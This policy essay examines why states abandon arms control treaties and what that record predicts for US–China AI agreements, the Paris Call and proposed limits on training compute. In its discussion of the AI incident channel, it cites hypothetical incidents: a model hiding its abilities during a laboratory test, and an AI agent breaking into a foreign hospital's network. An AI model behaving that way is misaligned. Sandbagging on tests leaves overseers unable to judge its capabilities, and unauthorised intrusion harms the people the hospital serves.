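Republicans came to distrust these agreements for reasons beyond partisanship. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a September 2025 symposium at which former officials and analysts explained their objections. Several had worked for the administrations that left treaties. J. D. Crouch took part in discussions about leaving the ABM Treaty, and Christopher Ford was a senior State Department official during the INF and Open Skies exits. Their reasons are therefore some evidence of what those administrations believed.

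Michaela Dodge raises the most fundamental objection, that political relations determine how many weapons countries want and arms control cannot improve those relations. She thinks friendly countries do not need treaties and hostile ones will not keep them, so arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", a phrase she takes from the strategist Colin Gray. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, used the same reasoning to argue that there is almost no chance of a useful agreement today, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China want to overturn it.

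Other speakers blamed American eagerness for agreements. Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state, thought American negotiators wanted the Iran deal so much that they gave way on nearly everything Iran disliked. Crouch complained that American officials first agree among themselves on a compromise that already considers Russia's interests, then concede more to the Russians, who begin with extreme demands. Senators made a similar complaint about Obama in 2010. Because of this suspicion, dovish presidents have to offer senators more in exchange for ratification.

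The sceptics' best evidence is about enforcement. Susan Koch, another former official, drew on a study of four violations: German rearmament after the First World War, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar case ended well. The Soviet Union admitted the breach and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless. Wars settled the German and Iraqi cases, and North Korea still has its weapons. In three of the four cases, the violator cared more about its weapons than other countries cared about stopping it.

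Ford thinks arms control can be valuable when "done right", but he argues that the United States takes too long to admit violations and longer still to act on them. More than ten years passed between Russia's first test of the illegal missile and the American exit from the INF Treaty, a delay he called "disgracefully long". His argument challenges the domestic explanation of exits. If Democrats stay in treaties the other side has broken because they are too attached to them, a Republican who leaves may only be acting on a violation that had justified exit for years, even though the timing would look partisan.

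That argument fits the INF Treaty better than the other exits. The United States did not leave the ABM Treaty or the Iran deal over a serious violation, and the allies nearest Russia wanted to keep the Open Skies Treaty despite Russia's violations.

Supporters of arms control answer Dodge by pointing to the treaties' overall record. The Council for a Livable World (2025), an advocacy group, credits agreements like New START with part of the fall in the world's nuclear arsenal from about 70,000 weapons to about 12,000. Dodge would reply that the largest cuts came in the 1990s because the Cold War had ended. She is probably right about the main cause, but treaties let each side check that the other was making the cuts. She also leaves out countries that are neither friends nor bent on war with each other. Russia, for example, roughly observed New START's limits during the war in Ukraine.

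Koch's four cases are a skewed sample, as she acknowledged, because all of them involve violations. They also support leaving less than the sceptics suggest. The United States won the Krasnoyarsk dispute by staying in the ABM Treaty and demanding for more than six years that the radar come down. It was lucky that Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, came to power during that time. Obama was also patient over the INF Treaty, but he imposed no sanctions, and Putin did not want better relations. Trump then ended the treaty, and with it Russia's obligation to destroy the missiles.

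## How common treaty exit is and what it costs

A list of the exits since 2001 includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agreements fail. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted withdrawals from all kinds of multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified such treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost a member.

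The number of withdrawals rose over those sixty years, but so did the number of states and treaties. Withdrawals stayed level or fell slightly as a share of all ratifications made up to that point. Withdrawal is still normal, with a state leaving a treaty about once every ten days from 1975 on.

Many of these exits were routine, such as a government dropping an old labour convention because it had ratified a newer one. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used the UN's treaty register to count the cases in which one state left while the other members remained bound. There were 572 up to 2010, about one for every 130 ratifications.

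Neither count includes treaties between two states. Helfer left them out, partly because their records are poorer, but noted that withdrawals from them are much more numerous. Since 1970, five treaties have limited American and Soviet or Russian missiles, warheads or missile defences. The United States withdrew from two of them, the ABM and INF treaties. START I and New START expired, and New START replaced the Moscow Treaty. Five treaties is a tiny sample, but two in five is so far above 3.5 per cent that the general record is a poor guide to treaties between nuclear rivals.

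### Leaving an organization and coming back

Withdrawals from international organizations are also uncommon. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organizations. The number has not been rising, and governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. The count ends before January 2026, when the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of those are among the roughly 90 formal organizations it belongs to.

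Neither populism nor nationalism systematically predicts withdrawal from international organizations. Some populist and nationalist governments have left, but many have stayed. Countries are more likely to leave if their policies have drifted away from those of other members, or if they are losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this as bargaining. A declining country has reason to press its demands before its position gets worse. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He dropped the threat after obtaining lower costs for the country.

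About half of the countries that leave an international organization later return. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. According to Helfer, the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization and came back within a few years. Returning governments often accepted that they had only paused their membership, and paid part of the dues they had missed.

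Most withdrawals involve one country with one grievance and do not spread, but departures by powerful states are an exception. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) that contagion is rare, but they cite their own earlier work as showing that it was a main driver of withdrawal. Both could be true if one exit raises the chance of another but that chance is very low to begin with.

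Exits also cluster when several governments reach the same judgment at once, as they did before the Second World War and early in the Cold War. This explanation fits the coordinated exits from the landmine treaty in 2025–2026 better than the idea that one state's exit prompted the others.

These findings apply only partly to arms control between rivals. The researchers counted only formal organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the ABM Treaty and New START. An organization usually survives the loss of a member, so a later government can rejoin, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the departure of founding members raises the risk of collapse. By contrast, the INF Treaty ended when the United States left, so there was nothing to rejoin. Since 2001, none of the states that left arms control agreements that survived, such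 as the Open Skies Treaty, has come back.

Rivals also have more to fear from one another. If the United States stops paying UNESCO, the other members lose money but become no easier to attack. If Russia builds a banned missile, its neighbours are immediately in more danger and can't safely wait years for a friendlier Russian government.

The bargaining explanation, that declining countries try to get better terms while they still can, also fits these cases poorly. The United States was far stronger than Russia when it left the ABM Treaty, and Russia was regaining power when it suspended the CFE Treaty.

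### The treaties that have held

Four large arms control treaties have lasted for decades with only one withdrawal among them. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts NPT membership at 191, which still includes North Korea, whose status the members never settled. CBW Events (2025) counts 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention and eight states outside it, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members. The figure for the Outer Space Treaty comes from an encyclopaedia article, *Outer Space Treaty*.

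| Treaty | Main restriction | In force since | Members | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | No nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | 118 | None |
| NPT | No new nuclear-armed states | 1970 | 191 | North Korea, 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No germ or toxin weapons | 1975 | 189 or 190 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | 1997 | 193 | None |

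One reason for this record is that most members gave up very little. Few of them wanted germ weapons, which are slow and hard to control. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before it negotiated the ban. Neither superpower had much use for nuclear weapons in orbit, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to aim.

Some states have also cheated on treaties without leaving them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Staying in a treaty can help a state hide its pursuit of a banned weapon, because leaving would alert the other members.

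Cheating on the biological weapons ban is especially easy because the treaty provides no routine inspections. Members can take a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the Council has never used its power to investigate one, and that any of its five permanent members could veto an investigation. A lack of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that members comply. Helfer similarly favours open withdrawal because it at least exposes the departing state to scrutiny.

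Still, the treaties have achieved some disarmament as well as keeping their members. Under the chemical weapons ban, governments have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991.

The NPT is the best example of a lasting treaty that requires something difficult of some members. Germany, Japan and South Korea could all build nuclear weapons, and each fears a nuclear-armed state nearby. American protection has made it easier for them to go without these weapons, much as NATO membership once made it easier for the Baltic states to give up landmines. If they lost confidence in that protection, the NPT would face a harder test than it has so far.

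The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is already under strain. In May 2026, its third review conference in a row ended without agreement on a final document. The United States blamed Iran, which it called "a prolific Treaty violator". Kimball thinks governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out (*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper (*Fars*, Парламентская газета, 2026).

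No state left the landmine ban in its first 25 years either. Then five members withdrew within two months, once they thought they had a serious military reason. A treaty can therefore look very durable while most of its members are content, but still lose members when some of them badly want the weapon it bans.

### Limits between great powers

A comparison of 22 European agreements on conventional forces since the First World War is more relevant to rivalry between states. Like the study of 24 American treaty decisions, it uses qualitative comparative analysis. It rates each agreement by how long it lasted and whether, and why, its members went to war. It counts thirteen agreements as full successes, four as complete failures, and five as somewhere in between.

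Rivalry between great powers led to failure when an agreement set numerical limits on each country's forces, had no demilitarised area and gave no real authority to an outside body. Examples are the INF and CFE treaties, the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, and the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany. Rivalry alone was not enough to end an agreement. The treaties that restrict military use of Norway's Spitsbergen islands and Finland's Åland islands have lasted for about a century.

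A plausible reason for the difference is that national limits fix a balance of power that may later change, as it did when Russia's former allies joined NATO. An agreement to keep soldiers off an island can survive such changes, as long as each side would rather leave it without troops than risk a fight over it.

The pattern is weaker than it sounds. On the study's scale from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), the two naval cases score 0, but the CFE Treaty scores 0.4 and the INF Treaty scores 0.6, which is closer to success than failure. The result therefore depends heavily on agreements that collapsed as Europe moved towards the Second World War. Other causes clearly matter too, since the 1999 Kosovo agreement, the 2008 Georgia ceasefire and the 2015 Minsk agreement on Ukraine all have the same combination of conditions, yet the study counts the first two as successes and Minsk as a complete failure.

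### How long the abandoned agreements lasted

The table measures from the date an agreement began to apply to the departing state. It leaves out START II and the nuclear test ban, which never entered into force.

| Agreement | Who left | Period | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | United States | 1988–2019 | 31 years |
| ABM Treaty | United States | 1972–2002 | 30 years |
| CFE Treaty | Russia | 1992–2023 | 31 years, but 15 until it suspended |
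| Open Skies Treaty | Russia | 2002–2021 | 20 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | United States | 2002–2020 | 19 years |
| NPT | North Korea | 1985–2003 | 17 years |
| New START | Both parties (expiry) | 2011–2026 | 15 years, but 12 until Russia suspended |
| Landmine ban | Five of Russia's neighbours | From 2003–2013 to 2025–2026 | 13 to 22 years |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania | 2011–2025 | 13 years |
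| Iran deal | United States | 2016–2018 | Just over 2 years |

These figures cannot show how long a typical arms control agreement lasts, because they include only agreements that a state has left. Suppose governments sign ten treaties in the same year, abandon three after 10, 20 and 30 years, and keep the other seven for at least 50. The abandoned treaties last 20 years on average, but most of the ten last more than twice as long.

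The figures also don't show which agreements were sturdier. Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies within about two and a half years, so their ages at that point differed mainly because they had started at different times. The INF Treaty had at least survived an earlier change from a Democratic to a Republican president, in 2001, whereas the Iran deal faced its first such change after one year. But the Iran deal is the only non-binding agreement of the three, and one case is too few to measure how much legal form matters.

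A long life can also be misleading, because a treaty may stop working years before it formally ends, as the CFE Treaty did.

### What a departing state loses

Other governments might trust a state less after it leaves a treaty. Schmidt measured this by how often other countries ratify multilateral treaties that the departing state has already joined. Ratifications might have fallen even without the withdrawal, so Schmidt used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members.

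Schmidt illustrates the method with an invented example. Before a state leaves a treaty, the two other members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties that the leaving state already belongs to. Afterwards they ratify an average of 0.5, a fall of 1. Over the same period, the average for four non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. Schmidt uses this fall of 0.5 to estimate how much the members' average would have fallen without the withdrawal. The rest of the members' fall, also 0.5, is the estimated effect of leaving.

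Schmidt's analysis covers 222 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010. It includes only the first withdrawal from each treaty, since later ones might be reactions to earlier ones. Over seven years, fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than comparable non-members did. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications in total instead of 368. Schmidt found no significant change in the behaviour of non-members.

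The method is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend had nobody left. Schmidt compared countries with similar trade, power, political systems and past cooperation with the departing state, and their ratifications had moved in parallel before the exit. Schmidt also repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no drop. This makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating, but it doesn't rule out another event that coincided with the withdrawal and mainly affected the treaty's members.

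Non-members' lack of reaction is surprising, because withdrawals are public and should make every government more cautious. Schmidt argues that governments react to broken commitments they have experienced themselves. After France left NATO's agreement on stationing allied forces in 1966 and told American troops to go, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but the Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with it.

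The effect was larger when a major power left or the treaty had many members. Withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. A change of leader in the departing country made little difference, so newly elected presidents may face reduced cooperation because of their predecessors' exits, even those they opposed, as Biden opposed the withdrawal from Open Skies.

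Applying these numbers to arms control is risky because only 9 of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, and the study leaves out treaties between two states. Of the arms control withdrawals since 2001, only North Korea's was both from a multilateral treaty and early enough to be included. The measure, a count of ratifications, is also indirect and gives a minor convention the same weight as a major one. A government that avoids a treaty because the United States belongs to it also gives up cooperation with all the other members, so this is an odd way to punish one country.

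Other research also finds that the costs vary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study in which countries that left economic organizations were less likely to make a two-country trade agreement the following year. In another, countries that left investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, because other treaties overlapped with the ones they left.

Even if Schmidt's estimate holds for arms control, the loss would be a weak deterrent. A president who believes that a treaty endangers the country is unlikely to keep it to avoid losing 29 ratifications spread over 25 countries and seven years, especially since successors would bear much of the loss. The deterrent is probably weakest for treaties between two rivals, because the only other member already has little goodwill to lose and other countries may not react at all. Fear that the rival will build the weapons the treaty had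 limited can deter a state from leaving. The United States had little fear of this in 2001, when Russia was short of money.

Schmidt's reasoning implies that leaving the Open Skies Treaty would have serious consequences for the United States, because the treaty was prominent and most of its other members were American allies. Trump withdrew anyway, over the allies' objections.

Drafters could make leaving harder, for example by requiring longer notice or by taking away benefits that only members receive. But Helfer describes a trade-off. If a treaty is easy to leave, more states will join and they may accept stricter limits, because they can undo a mistake, but they may also leave as soon as a limit becomes inconvenient. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and others will stay and break the treaty.

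## The AI agreements that exist or have been proposed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and a group of countries and companies had promised to share similar alerts. Both are political commitments. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and excludes national defence. Agreements that would limit AI development exist only as researchers' proposals.

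### A channel for AI incidents

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet next in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

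Each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The two accounts otherwise match closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording.

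Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, whereas the White House uses it for AI in general. This difference could matter later, because a government that wanted to keep an embarrassing incident quiet could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. AI incidents are harder to define. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network would probably count. A model that hides its abilities during a laboratory test might be a more important warning, but other governments would not know about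 it unless the developer's government told them.

The published terms include no inspections or data exchanges, so each country would have to trust the other to report incidents. Trust may be enough in some cases. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, the United States would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. It would have much less reason to report an incident that revealed how advanced its models were.

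Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel before the September summit, described a wider purpose for it on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country would have to delay or change a model because of what it learned.

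### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September Trump had been reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen he told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Three days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

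Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He counted an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

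The first rule covers every military decision, including a single drone's choice of target, but the second covers only major actions, so it might allow that drone to fire by itself. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer launched the drone that morning.

China's official account contains neither rule. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no guardrails and no military AI, and the only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm goods and energy.

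The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because governments leave things out of their summaries, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But when Xi and President Biden made a similar commitment in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments reported it. After Shenzhen, only American officials described an agreement on military AI, and they did so in interviews. The leaders did put their promise to discuss nuclear risks into a joint text with Putin. China has therefore not publicly accepted the obligation that Bessent described.

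Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by late November how the military understanding would work. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its operators approve each strike in wartime, and the operators could switch off the approval step with a software update after the inspector left.

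### The Paris Call

France's agreement includes companies as well as states. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

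Companies do not sign arms control treaties, but it makes some sense for them to sign an AI agreement, because they build the models and usually learn of an incident before any government does. The main verification measure in the Paris Call is outside testing, and the words "where appropriate" seem to let each signer decide when to accept it. A signer could also stop observing the declaration without giving notice. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

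### A proposal to limit training

Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. The most detailed proposal is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, but acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

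Their main limit is on the computing power used to train a model, measured in total arithmetic operations. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The higher threshold is low by the standards of leading developers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit.

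The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, or roughly 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The chip rule would therefore be good at stopping secret runs above the ban, but much worse at stopping smaller runs that should have had approval.

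The INF Treaty is a useful precedent for this design. It banned a whole class of missiles, so any missile of that class that an inspector found was a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with it. Similarly, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would break the proposed agreement whatever the chips were computing. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways to monitor them remotely. Unlike the INF inspections, which ended long before the ban did, these checks would have to last as long as the limits applied.

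Limiting computing power is not enough, because better methods let developers get more from each operation. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would produce a model that once took eight times the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade monitoring. Checks would include interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. These research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and a large data centre uses a noticeable amount of electricity, but a few researchers can develop a better training method without leaving any comparable sign.

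The limits would have to apply everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. It would put export controls and sanctions on countries that refused to join, and would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary. A member that withdrew would presumably face the same treatment, so it would gain much less freedom by leaving than the United States did when it left the INF Treaty.

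The proposed halt has no set end date and could last for decades. The conditions for ending it, which Finke quotes, include an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Meanwhile, the United States would give up its lead, all members would lose some benefits of better AI, and inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets. Scher and his co-authors accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. A government that thought the chance was far smaller would have little reason to sign.

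### When should the limits end?

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a similar limit on computing power is in place and asks how governments would decide to relax it. In his scenario, NATO's members and China sign, while a country with a smaller but still significant ability to develop AI stays out. He also assumes that signatories cannot shut down one another's AI systems, so a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

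A fixed end date would be the easiest condition to verify, and it has many precedents in arms control. But the limit would end on that date whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expected it to lapse could also spend the last years preparing to expand, and interested parties would know when to lobby.

The other conditions for relaxing the limit fit the danger better but are harder to agree on. Governments could wait for a council of experts to declare AI safe, but they might not accept its judgment, since one might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. They could relax the limit after a period without serious incidents, but someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with weak models is poor evidence that stronger ones are safe. They could also wait until countries had created a joint AI project, but any country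 whose membership was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

Finke concludes that nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the limits, so he adapts the approach of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed to research and cooperation, then agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone loss, he would reverse the order. The limits would apply immediately, and members would settle those conditions later.

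Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. All members would have to accept the conditions, which is meant to keep them from being too lax or too strict. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives considerable power to a member that wants the limits to end, since it could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members decide if unanimity looks unlikely.

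A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke derives this period from the case he considers most likely, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If the outsider began on 1 January and a member gave notice the same day, the member would no longer be bound when the data centre opened on 1 May. With six months' notice, the member would stay bound until July while the outsider trained its model.

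If the member took six weeks to discover the construction and decide to leave, the outsider would have a six-week head start. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall, and that good monitoring of the world's chips would give earlier warning. Four months is already shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a survey he cites.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He points to the disputes over the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and to the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers. The naval treaty is weak support, because its fixed term delayed Japan's exit without giving Japan a reason to stay. Members could leave from the end of 1936 if they gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave on the first permitted date.

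The table compares the AI agreements and proposals with the Iran deal and New START.

| Agreement or proposal | Legal form | Parties | Verification | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal (2015) | Political commitment, partly backed by a binding UN resolution | Iran, United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China, EU | International inspectors, with daily access to the main enrichment plant | No withdrawal clause or notice period; Iran could stop complying if sanctions returned |
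| New START (2011) | Treaty | United States, Russia | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, notifications | Ten-year term, one extension of up to five years; supreme-interests clause with three months' notice |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment, announced separately | United States, China | None | None |
| Shenzhen understandings on guardrails and military AI (November 2026) | Spoken understandings, reported only by American officials | United States, China | None | None |
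| Paris Call (November 2026) | Declaration | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None needed |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Proposed binding agreement | United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Chip tracking, inspectors at monitored sites, interviews, whistleblowers | No set end date; limits last until superintelligence can be developed safely |
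| Finke (2026) | Proposed binding agreement | NATO members and China | Left to other proposals | Five-year term, then agreed conditions, a two-year extension or expiry; withdrawal for extraordinary events with four months' notice |

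## What the record predicts for AI agreements

Most of the causes that ended arms control agreements would threaten a limit on AI training more than they threatened limits on missiles or mines. The US–China channel for AI incidents is less vulnerable to them because it requires little of either country. The table's judgements about each cause are inferred from the exits since 2001. Researchers who compare AI with arms control have written mostly about verification and institutions, and apart from Finke they have said little about why members leave.

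| Cause of exit | Earlier example | Effect on a limit on AI training | Effect on the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat from a non-member | China's missiles and the INF Treaty | Stronger | Weak |
| Ambiguous evidence of a violation | Russia's 9M729 missile | Stronger | Moderate, because silence is hard to interpret |
| Technology that outruns the text | The RS-26 missile and the INF Treaty's range rule | Much stronger | Weak |
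| A new leader | Trump and the Iran deal | Somewhat stronger | Weak, unless a party campaigns against it |
| A commitment that binds one side more | New START and Russia's tactical weapons | Stronger | Weak |

### How each cause would act on AI

China needed decades to build the missiles that made the INF Treaty look one-sided, but an outsider that obtained enough AI chips might catch up with the members of an AI agreement within months. Export controls on chips would give the members a remedy that the United States lacked against China's missiles, but the controls would become less effective as more countries learned to make chips.

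The United States took about five years to confront Russia over the 9M729 tests, even though a missile test has a launch site and a flight path to observe. A banned training run would use the same chips as permitted work and might look identical from outside the building. Doubt about compliance can delay a state's exit from an agreement as well as cause it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the arms control process. A government that expected to fall behind within months would be less patient and might leave an AI agreement on weaker evidence than Obama had in 2014.

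Russia took about 24 years to exploit the loophole in the INF Treaty's range rule. A limit on computing power would start to lose its effect in the first year, as developers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI and also concluded that agreements must adapt to new technology. Adapting has been hard in one of the five, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology and decide by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. If an AI agreement also required consensus and needed a new threshold every year, a dissatisfied member could block each update.

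A new American president could drop a non-binding AI agreement as quickly as Trump dropped the Iran deal. But a Republican president set up the incident channel, and Democrats have usually supported arms control whichever party negotiated it, so a Democrat who took office in January 2029 would probably keep the channel. A limit on training would be in more danger because it would cost AI companies and their investors money for as long as it lasted, which would give them a reason to support candidates who promised to end it. Arms manufacturers had less reason to oppose the INF Treaty, which banned one category of weapon but let them sell governments many others.

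It would also be hard to write a limit that bound the United States and China equally. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. As with nuclear arsenals, a common limit would let China catch up, while a freeze at present levels would make the American lead permanent. Either way, one government would start with a grievance it could later use to justify leaving.

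### Notice periods and the speed of AI

AI can change much more during a notice period than a missile force can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2<sup>n/3.6</sup> over a notice period of *n* months.

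| Notice period | Where it appears | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT, New START | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty, INF Treaty, landmine ban | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10-fold |

In November 2026, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, which is less than one working week. At the same rate of improvement, they would reach about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks, six months later. By contrast, the United States first sent a new launcher abroad more than five years after giving notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, so six months' warning gave Russia and China plenty of time.

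The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This would put growth over six months between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside AI companies, for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

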